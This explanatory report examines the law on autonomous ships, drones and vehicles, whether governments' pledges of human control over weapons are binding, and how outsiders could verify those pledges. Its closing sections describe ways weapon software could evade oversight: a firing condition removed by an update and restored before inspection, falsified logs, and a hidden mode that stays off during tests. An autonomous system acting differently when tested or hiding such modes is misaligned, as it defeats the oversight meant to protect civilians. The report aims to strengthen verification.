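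A crew does not guarantee compliance either. Seven sailors died in 2017 when the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship. gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, blamed the bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action. The NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* (2023) reports that neither a US Coast Guard cutter nor the small boat it hit had kept a proper lookout before a fatal collision off Puerto Rico in 2022. Software should have to meet the standard in the rules, but the fair comparison is with real crews, who make mistakes.

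#### The collision on Lake Erie

On 10 August 2024, a crewless research boat belonging to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a civilian US agency, collided with a 45-foot pleasure boat on Lake Erie. The accident shows how a crewless boat can have a human monitor and still have no lookout. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) describes the findings that investigators released on 27 October 2026.

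The research boat was less than five metres long, and only about 30 cm of its hull showed above the water. Its software kept it in one area by returning it to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres). The boat could not assess or avoid nearby traffic. A remote pilot monitored it from shore, but the NTSB found this monitoring passive and insufficient for the conditions. One person suffered a minor injury, and the research boat, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

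No human-control pledge applied, because the boat was civilian and unarmed. Even if a government had promised "human involvement" in every autonomous craft, the remote pilot would arguably have satisfied that promise. The lookout rule is stricter because it depends on whether anyone or anything can detect an approaching vessel in time. On the patrol boat, an operator busy with the gun's cameras therefore does not count as a lookout for traffic behind the boat.

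The NTSB also found no industry-wide US standards for how visible such craft should be or how well they should avoid collisions, and asked the Coast Guard to write some. GAO, the congressional watchdog, has pointed out that American shipping law generally requires crews to be on board and in control, or was written on the assumption that they would be.

### The international code for autonomous ships

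The most detailed international rules for crewless merchant ships are in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted this voluntary code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships under the main treaty on safety at sea, and the IMO invites governments to apply it as far as practicable to cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage. It excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service.

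The patrol boat is therefore outside the code, and would be even if it were not a warship. The code is still a useful comparison because it shows what civilian regulators think a ship needs when nobody is steering by hand.

| What the code recommends | How the patrol boat compares |
|---|---|
| A human master is responsible at all times and can intervene when necessary | The operator can intervene only while the link works |
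| The master approves the voyage plan and any change to it | The operator approves the area, but the computer plans the route |
| The ship enters a predefined safe state if it leaves its operating limits | It goes home, though the navy would have to show that this is safe in traffic |
| Someone can override the navigation system immediately, by means independent of that system | It would need a separate way to stop or take over the boat |
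| The ship records its operations and keeps the data for at least 30 days | The navy could easily add this |

The recommendation on voyage plans is stricter than anything in the pledges or the United Nations text on autonomous weapons. A merchant ship's software should not change the approved plan without the master. The code treats collision avoidance separately, so the software may still deviate from the route within set limits, for example to avoid a ferry. As Türkiye reads the United Nations text, an autonomous weapon could change its own route within authorised parameters.

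The code requires the master to be on board only if other people are on the ship. Remote operators may keep the watch from shore, and national authorities may treat their control centre as directly connected to the ship's bridge. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, one delegation objected that nobody had enough experience with such centres to decide this, but the committee kept the provision. The code gives some support to the American view of remote crews, although a safety code for cargo ships cannot settle the meaning of "warship".

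According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on the framework for a trial period is scheduled for December 2026, and a mandatory code is expected to be adopted in 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. If the mandatory code keeps the same exclusions, a remotely operated cargo ship will then need a master who can intervene, while an armed boat of the same design will need one only if its government requires it.

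### In the air

The 1944 Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, does not apply to state aircraft, which include military, customs and police aircraft. An air force can therefore fly a drone that no civil regulator would approve. But Article 3 still requires military aircraft to have permission to fly over another state, and requires governments to write the rules for their own state aircraft with "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft".

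The convention does not define due regard, but American military rules give it some content. Over the high seas, military pilots may leave the civil air traffic system if they have a way to keep clear of other aircraft, such as radar or, in good weather, their own eyes. A drone has no pilot on board to look out, so it needs sensors that do the same job, help from ground radar, or airspace closed to others. None of these options requires a human to fly the drone. A crewless wingman with good sensors might keep clear of an airliner better than a remote pilot with a narrow camera view.

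Article 8 requires pilotless aircraft to have special authorisation to fly over another state, and requires governments to control their flights so that they do not endanger civil aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, treats an aircraft as pilotless under this article if no pilot is on board, even when someone flies it from the ground. The US Navy, by contrast, thinks that a remote crew can take the place of a crew on board a ship.

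Since the convention excludes state aircraft, Article 8 probably does not bind military drones directly. That makes little difference to flights over another country, because Article 3 already requires permission for them.

Civil aviation's requirement for a human goes further than any pledge about the use of force, because it covers even an unarmed aircraft carrying parcels. In 2011 ICAO concluded that, for the foreseeable future, crewless aircraft could join ordinary civil traffic only if they had a remote pilot, which ruled out fully autonomous ones.

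Armed forces can legally avoid that requirement, but may find it harder in practice. In May 2013 Germany cancelled its Euro Hawk reconnaissance drone after spending more than half a billion euros on it. A main reason was that approval to fly in European airspace, where the drone would have had to avoid other aircraft, could have cost about as much again. The drone was unarmed, so a pledge on weapons would not have affected it.

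In May 2026, two Ukrainian drones entered Latvian airspace without permission and hit an oil facility. The entry raises a question of air law whatever its cause, but the cause determines whether a promise that humans will select targets would have covered the incident. If jamming only pushed the drones off course, the promise would not have covered it, because this was a navigation failure. If the drones locked on to the facility by themselves, the promise would have applied, because no human had chosen that target.

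### On the road

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. This was once a stricter requirement for human control than almost any in military policy. Since an amendment took effect in 2022, an automated driving system can satisfy the requirement if it complies with national rules on both the technology and its use.

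National law often exempts military vehicles from traffic rules. Germany's traffic regulations exempt the armed forces only when their official tasks urgently require it, and only with due consideration for public safety, so a driverless army lorry could not run red lights simply because it belonged to the army.

US federal safety standards do not apply to vehicles that manufacturers build to military specifications and sell directly to the armed forces. A driverless lorry built and sold to the army this way would therefore not have to meet the standards that apply to a haulage company's lorry. EU approval rules similarly exclude vehicles made only for the armed services.

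### Military exclusions from AI laws

The two most prominent laws on AI also exclude defence, so they do not fill these gaps. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same steering software to a navy and to a ferry operator, the exclusion covers only the navy's use, because of the word "exclusively".

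However, the exclusion makes less difference to navigation than it might seem, because the Act mostly leaves detailed safety requirements for ships' equipment, road vehicles and civil aircraft to separate laws on those products. Even a civilian boat's autopilot would therefore not have to meet most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI directly.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats AI that performs major functions in the operation of transport as potentially "high-impact", and companies that provide high-impact AI must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. The Act exempts AI used only for national defence or security, as specified by presidential decree. The law could therefore require human supervision of a Korean ferry that steers itself but not of a naval patrol boat with similar software.

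There are sensible reasons for such exclusions. A civilian inspector could not easily examine how a warship avoids jamming without learning military secrets, and a combat vehicle may have to drive without lights. But few of these reasons apply to a patrol boat passing a ferry in peacetime, and the people on the ferry face the same danger whoever owns the boat.

### What military safety rules require instead

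Armed forces have their own safety rules. Under British defence policy, where the law exempts the armed forces, the Ministry of Defence's arrangements should produce results at least as good as the law would, so far as is reasonably practicable. Those arrangements were still unsettled for crewless vessels in September 2026.

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, is more specific. Engineers first rate software by how much control it has over hazardous equipment. The highest category is for software that acts by itself when nobody can step in to prevent an accident. They then combine this rating with the worst harm a failure could cause. Software that steers an armed boat among ferries could kill people if it failed, so it would belong in the most demanding class, which requires safety analysis of the code and in-depth testing. If a separate safety mechanism had time to intervene,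 the control category would be lower, but the standard would still require the same analysis and testing for potentially fatal failures.

This is a better safeguard for navigation than a general promise of human control because it forces engineers to consider what happens if the operator responds too late. Its weakness is that the department applies it to itself, and an official who is senior enough may accept a risk that the engineers could not remove.

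### Two accidents in US Navy tests

Such rules did not prevent two accidents in 2025. In July, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one made by Saronic stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a boat made by its rival BlackSea hit the stalled boat, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and based its account on a dozen people familiar with the programme. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat approached at high speed.

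A few weeks earlier, a support boat had been towing another BlackSea craft when the towed craft suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain was thrown into the water but rescued. Reuters reported that the Pentagon's innovation unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) lists software problems, communication failures and human error among the causes of the setbacks.

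A pledge about lethal force or the choice of targets would not have applied to either accident, because neither boat was attacking anything. A pledge to keep all weapon systems under human control might have covered the boats if they were armed, but it would not have addressed what went wrong, since people were already supervising both tests. In the collision, the moving boat needed to detect a stationary one and slow down or turn in time, as the rules on lookout, speed and avoiding action require. In the towing accident, a lock that kept the engine from engaging under tow would have helped more than another supervisor.

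The NTSB published its findings on the NOAA boat's accident on Lake Erie, with six recommendations and the reasons for them. The fullest public account of the Navy boats' accidents came from leaked videos and unnamed people who spoke to a news agency.

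## Whether a pledge binds a state and whether anyone can check it

Letting the patrol boat's gun choose its own targets would break the government's human-control pledge. Whether it would also break the law depends partly on whether the pledge created a legal duty. A government can bind itself in international law by a public statement alone, without a treaty or anything in return, but the conditions are strict and the pledges on human control probably do not meet them. Even a binding pledge would be hard to enforce, because the difference between a boat that waits for an order and one that does not can be a few lines of software.

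### When a statement creates a legal duty

The rule comes from a dispute over French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, to stop the tests. France refused to take part, but its government made several public statements in 1974. In June the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series. France also told New Zealand in a note that the summer tests would be the last atmospheric ones "in the normal course of events". On 25 July the president told a press conference, without that qualification, that they would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed that he had left the qualification out.

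In Australia's case, the ICJ (1974) held that these statements, taken together, bound France. A public statement creates a legal duty if the state intends it to, and no other state has to accept it or even reply. The court also held that France had no arbitrary power to change its mind. Since Australia had in effect obtained what it wanted, the court found nothing left to decide. The ICJ's *Nuclear Tests Case* (1974), the parallel judgment for New Zealand, also treated the French statements as resolving the dispute. In September, before the French defence minister's last statement, Australia's attorney-general had told the Senate that France had given Australia nothing that protected it in law.

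Twelve years later, in the *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso / Mali)* of 1986, the ICJ was more cautious. In 1975 Mali's president had told a news agency that his government would obey an African mediation commission even if it put the disputed border with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, through Mali's capital. Burkina Faso argued that this bound Mali, which called the remark "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences". The judges found no legal commitment and thought a court should be especially careful with a statement that has no particular recipient. They also noted that France could hardly have negotiated a settlement without weakening its claim that its nuclear tests were lawful, so a unilateral statement was the only way it could commit itself. Mali, by contrast, could have signed an ordinary agreement with its neighbour but had not done so.

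The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that helps to codify international law, later set out the rules. The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) and the court's rulings suggest four questions to ask about a pledge:

- Who spoke? Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office. Other ministers may be able to do so within their own field.
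- To whom? A statement can address one state or the whole world, in speech or in writing.
- How clearly? The terms must be clear and specific.
- Did the state intend to be bound? The evidence includes the words, the circumstances and how other states reacted.

A claim against Rwanda failed because the statement it relied on did not meet the requirement of clarity. Rwanda's justice minister had told a United Nations commission that the country would shortly withdraw its remaining reservations, the exceptions a state makes when it joins a treaty. The ICJ (2006) accepted that a justice minister's statements might sometimes bind the state. But this minister had not named the treaty at issue or given a date for the withdrawal, and was presenting general policy on human rights. The court called the statement at most a "declaration of intent, very general in scope".

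### The British pledge of June 2013

Alistair Burt's statement to the House of Commons on 17 June 2013 is a good test case because it is emphatic. According to Hansard, he said that "as a matter of policy" British weapons would always operate under human control, "as an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority".

Burt was a junior minister at the Foreign Office, so he could not bind the country by virtue of his office, as the foreign secretary could. But he was speaking for the government on an international question within his department's remit, and after the Rwandan case a court might well accept his authority.

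His audience is a bigger problem, because he was answering an MP in a late-evening debate, not another government. The French president had also been talking to journalists, but two states were already suing France over the tests he was discussing, while nobody was suing the United Kingdom over autonomous weapons. In the pledge's favour, the debate was about a United Nations report, and the government gave the United Nations a similar assurance in 2024.

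The wording is only partly clear. "Always" and "absolute guarantee" are about as firm as political language gets, but "human control" is vague, unlike "atmospheric nuclear test". Asked how much control was enough, Burt promised "an appropriate level of command authority and control" over selecting and attacking targets. A court could probably identify an extreme breach, such as a weapon that searched a continent for targets with no human limits, but it would struggle to judge most weapons that anyone is likely to build.

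The pledge is weakest on intention. Burt said that British policy was stricter than the law in some areas, but he declined to turn it into a formal moratorium. He ended by saying that the government must "reserve the right to develop and use technology as it evolves", within international law. Article 36's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots* describes a follow-up letter in which he again stressed that he did not want to close off the option. France had also insisted throughout that its tests were lawful, and the court still held that it was bound. But French ministers had dropped their qualification by October 1974, whereas Burt included his in the same speech as the promise. The United Kingdom could also have supported an international moratorium, but according to Nia Griffith, the MP who had called the debate, it was the only state at the Human Rights Council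 to oppose one.

Even if a series of statements can bind a state when no single one would, a court would more likely see the British series as a policy that ministers keep adjusting than as a commitment they regard as binding. Lord Astor had made the same promise as Burt in March 2013, and in the 2014 answer that Article 36 reproduces, he referred back to Burt's statement as the government's clear policy. But the British statements have become looser over a decade, moving from "control" to "involvement", whereas the French ones became firmer over four months. Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* records a June 2025 exchange in which a defence minister, asked about preventing harm from autonomous capabilities, cited legal obligations, the values of society and IHL.

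Another state might instead argue that it had relied on the pledge. Bolivia tried this after Chile repeatedly said it was willing to negotiate Bolivia's access to the sea. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018), the argument failed because Bolivia could not show that it had changed its position to its own detriment or to Chile's advantage. The court also found no general rule of international law that protects one state's legitimate expectations of another. A neighbour of the state that owns the patrol boat would therefore need to show, for example, that it had opened its waters to the boat because of the pledge and had been harmed as a result.

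The British pledge is probably not binding in international law, and some of its strongest supporters seem to have assumed this. Article 36 (2013) called the pledge a commitment made in Parliament but still asked for a new international obligation to keep individual attacks under human control. Other texts are more clearly non-binding, such as the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, whose title identifies it as political.

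### Would a binding pledge cover steering?

If a court did find Burt's pledge binding, the Guiding Principles would require it to resolve any doubt about the scope of the duty by reading the pledge restrictively. "The operation of our weapons" could mean firing them or everything a weapon system does. The restrictive reading is firing, which leaves out the patrol boat's steering. The ministry's narrower phrase from the same period, "the weapon command and control chain", supports this reading. UNA-UK's *MoD and FCO respond to letters on Killer Robots* quotes it from a letter by the armed forces minister, Andrew Robathan.

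The French case later showed how narrow such a reading can be. When France resumed nuclear testing underground in 1995, New Zealand went back to the ICJ and argued that its concern had always been radioactive contamination from any kind of test. The court dismissed the request, with three judges dissenting, because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests. By the same reasoning, a promise about firing weapons would not extend to steering merely because both can kill people.

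The best reply is that the restrictive rule applies only where there is real doubt, and that a court must consider the context before deciding whether there is any. The rule is meant to keep a promise within its limits without making it pointless. Burt said his guarantee was meant to ensure oversight, authority and accountability in the use of weapons. For a weapon that searches for its own targets, a pledge that left out the limits on area and duration would guarantee almost none of these.

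That argument is convincing for a loitering munition, but it does not show that a human-control commitment covers the patrol boat's autopilot, because an operator can oversee and be accountable for the gun whether a person or a computer is steering.

A binding pledge would also be harder to drop. Under the Guiding Principles, a state cannot revoke one arbitrarily, and a court would consider whether others had relied on it and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed. A government could be expected to argue that circumstances had changed if its enemy had just fielded thousands of autonomous boats.

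### What holds a government to its word at home

In domestic law, ministers can change a pledge much more easily. A British minister's statement to Parliament is not legislation, so a later minister can replace it with another statement. Parliament did not have to vote when "control" became "involvement". The government that took office in 2026 could rewrite the 2022 policy in the same way, and it has, as Cole and Wilkinson put it, doubled down on its AI ambitions.

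An internal policy, such as JSP 936 or the American directive, often has more practical force than a speech because officials have to follow it and their superiors can discipline them if they do not. But senior leaders can amend it or, in the American case, waive parts of it.

English courts sometimes hold public bodies to their stated policies. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office had acted unlawfully when it detained foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. A defence ministry that published one rule on human control and secretly followed another would be acting similarly. But the prisoners had lost their liberty, which gave them an obvious reason to sue. Someone challenging a weapons policy would have to show a sufficient interest and find evidence of a breach, and judges are generally reluctant to overrule ministers on defence.

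Broad political promises are harder still to enforce. In 2008 the High Court rejected a claim that the government had to hold a referendum on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty because it had promised one on an earlier, similar treaty. If the patrol boat ran down a fishing vessel in peacetime, the victims' families would do better to sue for negligence, which would not require the pledge.

Parliament can apply political pressure. MPs can question ministers, committees can investigate, and by convention a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should resign. This deters ministers from lying about what British weapons do now, but it does much less to stop a change of policy, since a minister who openly announces a new rule has misled nobody. The Lords committee that asked for a definition of autonomous weapons in 2023 could not make the government adopt one. Only an Act of Parliament would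 prevent ministers from changing the rule by themselves. Even an Act would be of limited use if nobody could tell whether the armed forces were obeying it.

### What an outsider can see

Australia could have checked the French promise without France's help, because an atmospheric nuclear test spreads fallout that instruments can detect thousands of kilometres away. Breaking a commitment about the patrol boat would leave no comparable evidence for other states to detect.

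Suppose the navy adds software that finds and tracks targets for the gun's operator. The gun fires when four conditions hold: the software has identified a target, it is tracking the target, the target is within range, and the operator has given the order. If a programmer deletes the fourth condition, the boat becomes an autonomous weapon, though its hull, gun, cameras and antennas stay the same. A navy with 20 such boats could convert them all overnight with one update and change them back before an inspection.

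Watching the boat in action would not settle much either. An observer who sees it fire cannot tell whether an order arrived, because the radio link is encrypted and carries video and other data all the time. A shot that came faster than a person could order it would be suspicious, but the designers could add a delay of a few seconds. A shot at a newly arrived vessel while jamming had cut every link would be much better evidence, since nobody could have approved that target. The Russian drones without antennas were an unusually clear case for the same reason, since a missing antenna can show that no operator was in contact. Finding a working antenna would not show that an operator made the decision.

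*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, lists secrecy and reliance on private contractors among the reasons for concern about human control. Even a government ministry may not know exactly what each update changes if it depends on a supplier for updates.

### Reviews, logs, tests and separate circuits

Governments could publish their weapons reviews. The United Nations report behind the 2013 debate asked states to be open about how they conduct these reviews, and Burt promised to place the British policy on them in the Commons library. That policy describes a procedure, not the findings on any particular weapon. A published review of the patrol boat could show which version of the software the lawyers had examined and what limits they had set, but not what the boat was running a year later. The navy would also have good reason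 to black out some of the most relevant parts. For example, an enemy who knew the lost-link rule could send the boat home by jamming its link.

Logs would show more about actual use. If the boat recorded every order and every shot, an auditor could check whether each shot had followed an order. The times would also suggest how good the control was, because an operator who approved every target within half a second of the software's suggestion was probably not exercising much judgement. However, the navy keeps the log and could falsify it. To guard against this, the navy could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. This would expose later tampering, but not a false entry made at the time.

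An auditor would also need to know whom the shots had hit. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, an auditor could confirm from a log that a person had authorised every shot and still not know whether civilians had been harmed.

Independent testers could put targets in front of the boat and withhold the order to fire. If the boat held its fire in all of 200 independent trials, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would fire without an order in less than about 1.5 per cent of similar encounters. That is a loose limit for a lethal weapon, and it assumes the boat behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The boat's software can read its position and the date, so a hidden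 mode for firing without an order could easily stay off at the test range. Testers who could read the code and confirm that the boat was running it would have a better chance of finding such a mode, but few navies would give foreigners that access.

The most promising remedy is to separate the firing circuit from the navigation computer. The gun would have its own small receiver that releases the trigger only on a coded order from the operator's console. With no connection between the two systems, a navigation update could not make the gun fire. Inspectors could examine a fairly simple circuit instead of a huge amount of code. The navy would have to rewire each boat to undo the separation, which would take longer and leave more traces than sending out an update.

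This still would not prove that a person had given the order. The navy could install a program ashore that sent the codes automatically without changing anything on the boat, so inspectors would have to examine the console as well. A separate trigger also would not stop an update to the shared camera software from mislabelling a fishing boat on the operator's screen. Such a trigger would be less practical on weapons that attack by steering into their target. Designers could put a separate lock on the warhead, but an operator would need a working link to open it during the attack, and forces buy many of these weapons because they work without a link.

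A domestic auditor with security clearance could learn a good deal from a sealed firing circuit, an inspected console and reliable logs. A rival state would probably have access to none of these, but it could check some promises about movement for itself. Another ship's crew cannot tell whether a person or a computer is steering a patrol boat, but they can see on radar whether it kept clear of a ferry or crossed an agreed line. A government that wanted to reassure its neighbours might therefore do better to promise where its armed boats will go than who will decide when they fire.
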